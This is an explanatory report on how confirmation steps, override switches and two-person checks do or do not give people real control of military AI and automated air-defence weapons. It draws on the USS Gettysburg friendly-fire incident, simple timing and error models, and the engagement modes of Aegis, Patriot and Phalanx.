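# Confirmation steps, override switches and two-person checks in military AI: when they give real control and when they fail

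## The safeguards and the ways they can be lost

Human control of military AI means keeping people in charge of weapons and targeting software that can do much of the work of finding and attacking targets on their own. Armed forces rely mainly on three safeguards. A confirmation step prevents a weapon from firing until a person approves. An override allows a person to stop a weapon that will otherwise fire, provided they act in time. A two-person check requires two people to verify or authorise an action before it goes ahead. Governments cite these safeguards when they say that a human remains responsible for the use of force. Critics reply that a person with a few seconds and one screen may have little control. Both can be right, about different weapons or about the same weapon on different days, so it is important to know the conditions each safeguard needs to work.

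Militaries have used autonomous weapons for narrow tasks for decades, as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Much of the evidence on these safeguards therefore comes from air-defence systems with no modern AI in them.

### One engagement, from radar contact to impact

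An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, from selection to impact. Someone or something has to detect an object, track it, classify it, decide to attack and fire, and there may then be a short time to abort. A US Navy accident shows all of these stages. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornet jets near the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser had a highly automated combat system, Aegis, but it was the commanding officer who wrongly decided to shoot.

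Detection and tracking were already impaired. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar problems, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

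Next the crew had to classify what they saw. The ship's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which recognises friendly aircraft by their transponders, was failing on and off without the sailors on watch knowing. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They tagged the two jets "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had been attacking the strike group for hours. A two-person check can catch a mistake at this stage if the second person looks at the track afresh, or at the firing stage if two people must both authorise the shot. The Gettysburg's nearest equivalent was what the Navy calls "forceful backup", in which crew members speak up when they think a decision is wrong, but a senior Navy officer told reporters that it was lacking.

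A confirmation step comes between the decision to fire and the launch, and the weapon does not fire until someone approves. An override acts at the same point, but the weapon fires unless someone intervenes. After launch, the only safeguard left is an abort command, which is an order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" on the Gettysburg's voice circuit. The battle watch captain, who could have ordered an abort, did not do so for almost five minutes, and The War Zone adds that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. The crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode and then another one launch, so an order might have mattered in the very short gap between the two. The first crew ejected before the missile hit their aircraft. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third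 jet but did not fire on it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the human's place in this sequence in terms of a loop. A confirmation step puts the human *in the loop*, where they must act before the weapon attacks. An override puts the human *on the loop*, where they watch and can intervene. When the human is *out of the loop*, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) calls "off the loop", the weapon selects and attacks its targets without human involvement.

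The US Department of Defense sets out its own definitions in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the loop terms. The American "in the loop" category is broader than its name suggests. It covers weapons that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, which includes fire-and-forget missiles. An operator may therefore count as in the loop after choosing a group without ever seeing the individual vehicles. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* works through a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval still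 covers finding and attacking them one at a time.

Boulanin and colleagues instead use "in the loop" to mean direct remote control, and "on the loop" to cover both authorising and vetoing an attack. A government that promises a human "in" or "on" the loop therefore commits to rather little until it says which safeguard it means.

The operator's position in the loop can also change while the machine stays the same. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target. The same drone could run either way, and a change of policy would be enough to switch it. The policy is also changing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09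 within 90 days.

### Sharkey's five levels

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) proposes a finer scale. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that argues for limits on such weapons, wrote it for the diplomats who negotiate on them in Geneva.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Nearest loop term |
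|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | In |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | In |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | In |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | On |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Out |

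Sharkey rejects level 3, the ordinary confirmation step, in which a computer proposes a single target and a person approves it. This is what most people picture when they hear that a human approves every strike. Sharkey argues that people reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate, and that stress easily takes away the attention and memory that slow reasoning needs. Fast reasoning settles an ambiguous scene at once, without looking for missing information. Someone relying on it may think that people loading rakes onto a truck are loading rifles, or mistake a man shooting at a wolf that is going after his goats for a hostile fighter. Proposing a single target encourages fast reasoning by supplying a ready answer. Level 2 has a milder form of the same problem if the program ranks its list, because people tend to take the top item.

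The verdict on level 3 rests on general psychology and a single experiment, in which people supervising simulated Tomahawk missiles did markedly worse when the computer's recommendations were wrong. That is thin support for rejecting a whole class of safeguard, and later experiments have had mixed results. The case against level 4 also has a legal basis that does not depend on psychology. Under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, and a weapon that attacks unless somebody objects reverses that presumption. This legal argument is much weaker when the target is an incoming missile with nobody aboard, but the Gettysburg's crew thought they were shooting at such a missile when their target had two people in it.

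Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the same committee, keep Sharkey's scale but let the required level vary with the mission and its setting. This seems more workable, because a ship under missile attack at sea and an aircraft over a city do not need the same safeguard. Banning level 4 everywhere would rule out defences that navies already depend on.

### Four ways to lose a safeguard

A safeguard can exist in the rules and be missing from the engagement. It can go missing in four ways.

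- Someone *switches it off*: a crew under heavy attack puts its weapon into automatic mode, a setting in which the weapon selects and fires without a separate human decision for each target, as the US Army's 1987 manual for the Patriot air-defence missile allows.
- Something *cuts it off*: an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, and the operator who has just noticed a civilian car can no longer call the attack back.
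- Someone *skips it*: a gunner who expects to be hit within seconds fires before the officer whose approval the rules require has answered.
- Routine *empties it*: an officer approves one computer-generated target after another with no time or material to check any of them.

These failures call for different remedies. Switching to automatic mode is usually a deliberate command decision, and sometimes a sensible one, so the argument is about who may make it and when. Link loss, the loss of the connection through which an operator watches and commands a weapon, depends partly on the enemy, but designers can choose whether the weapon then stops, returns, destroys itself or carries on. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles and then dives into its target, could keep chasing a selected target without a link, according to Just Security.

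An approval given without real review is harder to detect afterwards than one that was skipped. A skipped approval leaves a visible breach that an investigator can find, but when every strike is logged with a name and a time, nothing in the log distinguishes an hour of thought from a click. Boulanin and colleagues say that if people merely rubber-stamp the machine's choice of target, the weapon is in effect an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

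Real cases do not always fit one heading. The commanding officer of the Gettysburg did approve the shots, but the work that should have supported that approval was missing. Navy officers told reporters that key members of the crew had "failed to execute" the steps that would have kept the ship from firing on friendly jets.

### What real control requires

Four conditions have to hold together before a person controls an engagement in more than name.

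The person needs enough time to understand the situation and to allow for the delay between a decision and its execution, which Boulanin and colleagues put at anything from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the link. How much a check can catch depends partly on how many seconds remain and partly on whether the person was already paying attention, and supervisors of reliable machines often were not. An American commander of Patriot batteries described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Specialists use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" when a person who has only been watching cannot rebuild a picture of events fast enough to act on it.

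The person also needs independent information. Sharkey calls for full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, and Article 36 (2016), a paper from a British campaign group, calls for accurate information about the technology, the intended outcome and the context. Neither fully explains why the information should be independent. If everything the approver knows comes from the system that proposed the target, the approver can check little beyond whether the proposal is consistent with itself. Adding a second checker doesn't solve this if both rely on the same source, because two officers who read the same faulty display will tend to make the same mistake.

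There must also be a working way to stop the weapon. Sharkey requires a means of rapidly suspending or aborting an attack, and the ICRC (2022) calls for rules that ensure "timely intervention and deactivation". An operator's stop button does not provide this if the link to the weapon is jammed.

The last condition is authority to refuse, which belongs on both Sharkey's list and Article 36's but appears on neither. An officer who has the time, the video and the button but expects to be punished for slowing down the target list is poorly placed to change the outcome. Boulanin and colleagues discuss a closely related idea, a user's discretion not to shoot, which includes showing mercy where the law does not require it.

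Control is nominal when a human has a role on paper but lacks the time, information, means or authority to change what happens. Human Rights Watch used this idea in its 2012 definitions, which counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. By that standard the Gettysburg is a mixed case, because its commanding officer had full authority to hold fire but very bad information. The investigators still treated the officer's role as real. They held that the officer had been able to understand and reduce the equipment and training problems beforehand, and called the decision to engage "neither responsible nor prudent".

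A person at a console is only one of three forms of control that Boulanin and colleagues distinguish. Commanders can limit the weapon itself, by target type, area, duration or a built-in fail-safe. They can control the surroundings, for instance with an exclusion zone that keeps airliners away. Or they can rely on interaction between human and machine, such as confirmation steps and overrides. Boulanin and colleagues argue that all three are necessary in most circumstances, and that where humans are too slow, the other two have to be stricter. This is probably the best answer to Sharkey's objection to short vetoes, because the veto is then not the only safeguard. But it depends on the other limits staying in place, and ICRC (2026) warns of a trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, militaries use such weapons.

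Staffing matters too. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people a robotic system needs:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

By the formula, one drone with one payload needs three people and ten such drones need 21, whereas Anduril advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". The formula can't settle how many people a swarm needs, because it assumes that every vehicle needs someone to mind it, an assumption that makers of autonomous swarms reject. It does show how far apart the two ideas of supervision are. It also has one person watching the target and another watching the machine, which is a division of labour rather than a two-person check, in which both people must verify the same action.

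### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Even with all four conditions in place, a person may misjudge the machine. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, when other available evidence shows the machine is wrong. In its active form, someone acts on bad advice. For example, the software labels a farm truck a rocket launcher and the operator approves the strike, although the video shows hay bales. In its passive form, someone fails to act because no alert came, as when a radar operator disregards an aircraft that is plainly closing on the ship because the system has not flagged it. People pay less attention to a system the more reliable they believe it is, and Boulanin and colleagues consider the risk especially high when one operator runs several systems at once.

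*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's correct advice. Boulanin and colleagues use the wider term "under-trust" and trace it mostly to systems with a record of false alarms. For example, a crew that has received many false missile warnings may well ignore a real one.

Both definitions depend on whether the advice was correct, which makes the biases hard to observe from outside. An officer who accepts 99 of 100 recommendations may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may have been right 99 times. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often the machine erred and how many of those errors the officer caught, and armies seldom publish either number. The Gettysburg case is also hard to classify. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and the identification equipment were working. In effect, the crew treated the absence of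 a friendly signal as information, when the equipment that should have produced the signal was broken. That looks like the passive form of automation bias if the crew had other evidence to weigh against it. The investigators thought the commanding officer did, since they judged the decision wrong against "the totality of information available".

Each kind of evidence on how well the safeguards hold up has limits. Arithmetic can prove that there is too little time for a check, but not that people check well when they have time. Manuals and design documents list a weapon's modes but mostly omit which ones crews use. Accident investigators reconstruct single failures minute by minute, but they do not count the engagements that went right. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually with volunteers who know that nobody will die. Nuclear forces have decades of experience with two-person rules,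 but much of it is still secret. Reporters on the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine come closest to describing current practice, but they depend on sources who are often anonymous or partisan. Legal texts establish what armed forces have committed to do, but not whether they do it.

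## Calculating what a human check can catch in the time available

Four small models cover most of the arithmetic that helps determine whether a person has time to check a target. They deal with the seconds available, the number of targets per reviewer, the difference between a confirmation step and an override, and the value of a second checker. All the inputs are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any weapon or crew, so the exact results matter less than how sensitive they are to each input.

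### The seconds a missile leaves

A crew defending a ship must launch its interceptor early enough to hit the incoming missile at a safe distance. What remains for a human decision is:

decision time = time for the threat to reach the last useful intercept point − interceptor flight time − tracking time

Suppose the radar detects a missile at 25 km and the system needs 10 seconds to establish a track. The crew wants to hit the missile no closer than 5 km away, using an interceptor that flies at 600 m/s. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 66.7 seconds to reach the 5 km point. The interceptor takes 8.3 seconds to get there, so the crew has about 48 seconds to decide after tracking. A missile flying at 900 m/s reaches the same point in 22.2 seconds, which leaves the crew about 4 seconds.

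Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to a twelfth, because tracking and interceptor flight take 18.3 seconds however fast the missile is. Above about 1,090 m/s, they leave no time to decide.

Both speeds are realistic. According to War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, the Exocet missiles that hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 took almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, and a Russian Kalibr would need 45 seconds. Those times work out to speeds of about 310 and 820 m/s. A US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the interval from detecting an anti-ship cruise missile to engaging it at less than a minute. CBS News reported that American crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to engage.

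*Missile Defense Problem*, a textbook chapter by Boord and Hoffman, instead fixes the reaction time at 10 seconds and calculates where the interceptor meets the incoming missile. With detection at 56 km, a Mach 1 interceptor meets a Mach 1 threat about 26 km out and a Mach 3 threat about 11 km out. Adding 20 seconds of deliberation to this example reduces those distances to about 23 km and 6 km, a small reduction for the slower missile but nearly half for the faster one.

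Better sensors can give the crew more time, but the improvements needed are large. To have 30 seconds against the 900 m/s missile, the crew would need to detect it at 48.5 km, almost twice as far away. Boord and Hoffman note that doubling the radar horizon against a low-flying missile requires mounting the antenna about four times as high. Where the horizon is not the limit, doubling the range takes 16 times the power. Attackers can also reduce the time available. If jamming or low flight delays detection until 12.5 km, even the slow missile leaves under 7 seconds. If four slow missiles arrive together and one officer has to judge each in turn, the 48 seconds must be divided among them, leaving 12 seconds for each.

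A crew can also gain time by accepting more danger. Letting the fast missile come within 2 km leaves about 12 seconds instead of 4, but with less room to recover from a miss. The "last useful" intercept point therefore depends partly on how much risk the commander will accept. The operator also spends part of the decision time noticing the alert, reading the display and giving the order, which leaves less time to think.

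### Twenty targets an hour, or 180

When software proposes targets on land, the number of targets limits human review more often than the speed of any one target does. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each target can handle 20 an hour, and one who spends 20 seconds can handle 180. If the software sends the slower reviewer 60 targets an hour, the backlog grows by 40 an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 320 targets are waiting, which is another 16 hours of work.

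Delays begin well before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because targets do not arrive evenly. Under the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and a fixed three-minute review, a target waits an average of 1.5 minutes for review when 10 arrive each hour, but 13.5 minutes when 18 do. During that wait, a targeted vehicle may move or a family may enter a targeted building.

A commander whose reviewers fall behind can add reviewers, let some targets lapse, or shorten the review. Shortening the review is easiest, because the existing staff can review all 60 targets at one minute each.

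The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from the Georgetown research centre CSET. An earlier CSET report, quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, gave the "ultimate goal" as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds from each of two people if both had to check it. Many tactical decisions are not strikes, so we cannot infer from this how long anyone looks at a target.

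A high number of strikes doesn't prove that review was hasty. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. That is about 42 an hour, which three reviewers on duty at all times could cover while spending three minutes on each target. Judging whether human control was real would require knowing how many people reviewed the targets and what they looked at.

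### Inherent and induced time pressure

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of time scarcity. Scarcity is *inherent* when the situation itself sets the deadline, as when a missile crew faces an incoming missile. It is *induced* when commanders press people, such as a targeting staff, to keep pace with the machine.

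Their example of induced scarcity is Gaza, where anonymous Israeli sources told reporters that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender. A separate article reported that automated target generation produced 100 targets a day. At that rate, one reviewer could spend three minutes on each target and finish in five hours, so reviewers would not have to hurry to keep up.

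Speeding up the machine creates this pressure even if nobody intends it. If finding a target takes two hours and reviewing it takes three minutes, the review is about 2% of the total time. If software cuts the search to 10 seconds, the same review is 95% of the total and becomes the obvious place to save time. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true only if commanders don't speed up the human step too.

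Amoroso and colleagues' example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between launch and impact. Supporters of AI in this role expect it to recognise an attack sooner and give leaders longer to think, but someone must then check whether the AI is right. If the AI saves three minutes and the check takes four, leaders have a minute less than before. Amoroso and colleagues expect such checks to be slow because an AI with good average accuracy can still be wrong about a particular alarm, it can make mistakes that no human would, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. They give no measured times, so they show only that checking could use up the time saved. Staff might also be able to verify the AI's warning during checks they would have done anyway.

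The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A commander can relieve induced pressure by adding staff or dropping a quota, and a required minimum review time would relieve it too, but no order can slow an incoming missile. Some cases fall in between. If an enemy artillery battery will move in five minutes, the deadline is real, but the commander can choose to let the battery go.

### What happens when nobody answers

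If the operator doesn't answer in time, a confirmation step blocks the engagement, while an override lets it proceed. Let *r* be the chance that the operator answers in time, and *c* the chance that an operator who answers recognises a wrong target. Under a confirmation step, a wrong engagement goes ahead only if the operator answers and misses the error, which has probability r(1 − c). Under an override, it goes ahead unless the operator answers and catches the error, which has probability 1 − rc. With r = 0.5 and c = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7, so a wrong engagement is three and a half times as likely under the override, even with the same operator and screen.

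The gap between the two safeguards is always 1 − r, the chance that nobody answers. With ample time, that chance is zero and the safeguards are equally good.

But a confirmation step also prevents some justified shots. Let *f* be the chance that an operator who answers rejects a genuine threat by mistake, say 0.1. A justified shot is then lost with probability 1 − r(1 − f) under a confirmation step and rf under an override. The difference is again 1 − r.

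| Chance of answering in time (r) | Wrong shots that go ahead: confirmation | Wrong shots that go ahead: override | Justified shots lost: confirmation | Justified shots lost: override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 70% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 94% | 91% | 1% |

As r approaches zero, a weapon with a confirmation step almost never fires, and a weapon with an override is in effect automatic. For a crew with 4 seconds to decide, r is close to zero.

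Which is worse depends on what the alarms are. If 95 of 100 alarms are enemy missiles and 5 are friendly aircraft, with r = 0.5, confirmation leads on average to 1 shot at a friendly aircraft and leaves about 52 missiles unopposed. The override leads to 3.5 shots at friendly aircraft and leaves about 5 missiles unopposed. Confirmation is better only if shooting at a friendly aircraft is more than 19 times as bad as leaving a missile unopposed. One missile can kill dozens of sailors, which helps explain why forces under attack move to overrides or automatic mode. Whitely (2001), in a technical journal from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a scenario in which a landing ship outside the fleet's data network survives because its defences react automatically to the one missile that gets through.

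For a planned strike, the same calculation favours confirmation. If 10 of 100 proposed targets are wrong, the break-even ratio falls to 9, and losing a justified shot does much less harm because the commander can often strike the next day. The argument from ships under missile attack therefore does little to justify overrides in planned strikes.

Nuclear forces face a more extreme version of this conflict. Political leaders demanded that the weapons always be effective and never be used without authority. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined these demands in *The Limits of Safety*, which the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes. The formulas above show why no setting of a single safeguard can satisfy both demands when the operator may fail to answer.

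### Why faster answers are worse answers

In practice, the chance that an operator responds in time (r) and the chance that an operator who responds catches a wrong engagement (c) are linked, because an operator who answers sooner has seen less. Suppose commanders press operators to respond faster, so that r rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and c falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The share of wrong engagements that go ahead rises from 20% to 63% under a confirmation step, but only from 70% to 73% under an override. Hurrying operators can therefore remove most of a confirmation step's advantage over an override, even though the step is still in place.

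In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the quality of a check depends on what the operator was doing beforehand. The paper is about industrial control rooms, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Operators who ran a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been supervising has had no such preparation, which causes the out-of-the-loop problem.

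Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. On the Gettysburg, nobody on watch knew that the identification equipment was failing. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and they could easily click "approve" in the same way.

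The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that designers install a computer because it decides better than a person, then ask a person to check it. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". If the person must follow the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that a person can follow. An armed force would then give up some of the speed it bought the system for.

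For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. This advice is harder to apply to weapons than to power plants. A reactor's automatic response is to shut down, which is usually safe. A ship has no similarly safe default, because firing may kill a friendly aircrew and holding fire may let an attacker sink the ship.

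*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge, takes a more favourable view of the operator. It argues that designers too often treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it. A single value of c does not account for the officer who senses that something is wrong and radios another ship. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens when only seconds remain.

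### What a second checker adds

A two-person check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The m² term is the share of errors that two fully independent checkers would both miss. The rest is shared error, meaning mistakes both checkers make because of the same source or for the same reason. For m = 0.2, both miss 4% of errors at ρ = 0, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% at ρ = 1. At those three values of ρ, the second checker catches 80%, 40% and none of the errors the first one missed.

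Engineers who rely on backup components face the same problem. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that they often multiply failure rates as if the components were independent, so that two parts that each fail once in 10,000 uses should fail together once in 100 million. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, because neither could handle a number that was too large. When failures are rare, even a slight correlation between them makes the multiplied rate badly wrong. With ρ at 0.01, two parts that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together about once in a million uses, 100 times as often as the multiplication predicts.

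Two checkers with separate equipment can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose two checkers have separate displays and never confer. Each catches all the obvious errors, which are half of the total, and misses 40% of the rest. Each therefore misses 20% of all errors, and both miss 8%, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Downer reports a similar pattern in experiments on differently designed backups, which were safer than identical ones but not as safe as full independence would imply. Using different kinds of evidence helps more than using separate equipment, as when US Navy navigators compare a satellite position with bearings on landmarks. For military AI, the equivalent would be a second officer with a separate sensor feed.

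Unlike components, people also know about each other. Sagan made this point about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that extra guards can make a site less secure. They may introduce a fault that defeats the whole system, such as a traitor among them. Guards may slack off because others are there (social shirking). The added protection may also encourage people to take more risks (overcompensation).

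In Sagan's numerical example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six provides no protection. A two-person check adds only one guard, which leaves each person 60% effective. If their failures are independent, the two together are 84% effective, which is better than one guard alone. The second guard would stop helping if each one's effectiveness fell to 50%.

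The larger collapse also depends on a debatable assumption. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) replaces the subtraction with a 15% proportional loss per added guard, and the force never collapses. Bunn adds that no public data show how strong shirking is. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, described in *How a System Backfires*, common faults could make extra guards counterproductive and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not backfire by itself. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, it can show that they are consistent but not how common they are. For pairs of checkers, laboratory tests and nuclear records are better guides than either model.

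A second check also takes time. If two people must approve a shot, and each independently has a 0.45 probability of approving a warranted shot in time, as in the confirmation example, both will do so only about 20% of the time. A two-person check is therefore much easier to justify for a planned strike than for missile defence.

### When delays and errors combine

The four models treat delays and errors separately, but in a real engagement they affect each other. A late radar track leaves less time, so the operator hurries and sees less, and the second checker gets the same late track.

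The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, calls a system tightly coupled when its steps must follow a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and when there is little slack beyond what the designers built in. Defending against the 900 m/s missile fits this description. If tracking takes 14 seconds instead of 10, the crew's 4 seconds are gone, while a crew facing the 300 m/s missile still has 44. Perrow counts weapon systems among those that are both tightly coupled and complex. In such systems, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and defeat the safeguards, so serious accidents are "normal" even though they are rare.

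Perrow also identifies a conflict over who should decide. Tight coupling favours central decisions and fixed responses because there is no time to consult, but complexity favours leaving decisions to the people closest to the equipment, who may be the only ones to notice something odd. An air-defence crew needs rules set in advance so that it can fire quickly, but a junior sailor who has just seen a returning helicopter on the display also needs the power to stop the shot.

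*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic about whether engineers can deal with such risks. Perrow does accept that designers can loosen a system. His example is air traffic control, where separation rules and narrow routes made delays less dangerous. A navy can do something similar by keeping its own aircraft out of the sector a ship is defending. The crew still has only 4 seconds, but far fewer of its possible targets are friendly.

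## What weapon designs show: automatic modes and software settings

Designers of air defences have known since the Cold War that a crew under attack may have only seconds to decide. Engineers built both a confirmation step and an override into the main American systems and let the crew choose between them. The form of human control in these weapons is therefore a setting, as it is in some of the newest AI-guided guns.

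### Eight modes in three weapons

Aegis, the combat system on the Gettysburg, has four modes. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then in charge of its missile-defence programme, described them in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. Patriot and Phalanx each have two engagement modes. Phalanx is the rapid-firing gun that ships use against missiles that have got past their other defences.

| Weapon and mode | What the machine does | What the crew does | Safeguard |
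|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | Almost nothing | Everything | Confirmation |
| Aegis, semi-auto | Suggests an action | Decides and fires | Confirmation |
| Aegis, auto | Prepares the engagement and in some cases fires | Fires or watches | Either |
| Aegis, auto special | Selects and fires | Watches | Override |
| Patriot, semiautomatic | Ranks targets by threat | Orders each engagement | Confirmation |
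| Patriot, automatic | Engages targets from its ranked list | Watches and can step in | Override |
| Phalanx, manual | Finds a threat and recommends firing | Fires | Confirmation |
| Phalanx, automatic | Searches, fires and judges whether it hit | Watches and can disengage | Override |

The names of modes and systems are a poor guide to who decides to fire. In Phalanx's "manual" mode, the gun finds a target, classes it as a threat and recommends firing, which is similar to what Aegis crews call semi-auto. Newer systems have the same problem. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) describes Lattice, Anduril's software for directing teams of uncrewed aircraft, as "human-on-the-loop", but also explains that Lattice only proposes actions and does not authorise lethal force by itself. The safeguard is therefore a confirmation step.

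When an Aegis ship is in one of its automatic modes, the crew makes many of the judgements before the fight by setting rules, known as weapons doctrine. The system then acts on the parameters they have chosen. A rule might cover any low, fast object that comes within a certain distance and gives no friendly signal. The sailors on watch also control what Druggan calls the "fire integrity switch", which must be set to firing before a missile can launch. The captain decides how much of the process to automate and is accountable for every weapon fired.

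Rules written in advance depend on sensor data. Because the Gettysburg's identification equipment was failing, the rule above could have led the ship to fire at a returning jet, much as its crew did.

In a Patriot battery, the operators in the control van pick the mode according to their unit's standing procedures. The US Army's 1987 manual also describes a separate automatic mode for identification, so a crew could leave both the identification of hostile targets and the timing of fire to the computer, which would use values and weights that people entered during setup. One operator starts and monitors engagements while the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. The second operator can object before anyone fires in semiautomatic mode, but in automatic mode has to notice a mistake and step in while the computer is already working through its list.

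According to the manual, the crew can still stop an engagement by switching off the radar's transmissions, which destroys any missiles the battery has in flight. This also ends the battery's active search and tracking, so the choice is hard for a crew that believes there are other incoming missiles.

### The case for a switch

Automatic modes exist because of mass attacks. The Navy began work on Aegis after concluding that its older weapons could not protect an aircraft carrier from many Soviet anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once. Druggan says the system's ability to cope with a raid is what matters, rather than its ability to cope with a single threat, and that a raid may now mix cruise, ballistic and hypersonic missiles. If ten of the slower missiles from the earlier example arrived together, one officer would have less than 5 seconds for each. If every shot needed approval, most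 of the missiles would get through, however good the officer's judgement.

By 2015, at least 30 countries, including the United States, had defensive weapons with automatic modes that people supervise, for use against attacks that come too fast for people to respond.

A switch also lets a crew take a weapon out of automatic mode. The former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, points out that Aegis and Patriot can revert quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the airspace. If a weapon had only an automatic mode, its crew would have to shut it down or leave those aircraft at risk. With a switch, the crew can use automatic mode for the few minutes of a raid and then go back to approving each shot.

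Work adds that people misidentify targets too. In an analysis of operations in Afghanistan, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those errors. This is a fair reason not to assume that a human decision is safe, but it doesn't show that an automatic mode would have made fewer mistakes. Soldiers judging people on the ground also face a very different task from a radar crew tracking missiles.

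Even people who want stricter rules accept much of this case. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum decision time for operators of AI weapons, because operators without a few seconds to think can end up rubber-stamping. But the proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems and lets operational commanders waive the minimum. Deveraux (2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, goes further and urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process in its policy, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Aegis fits that approach, since its crew makes real decisions about rules, modes and the firing switch before any missile appears.

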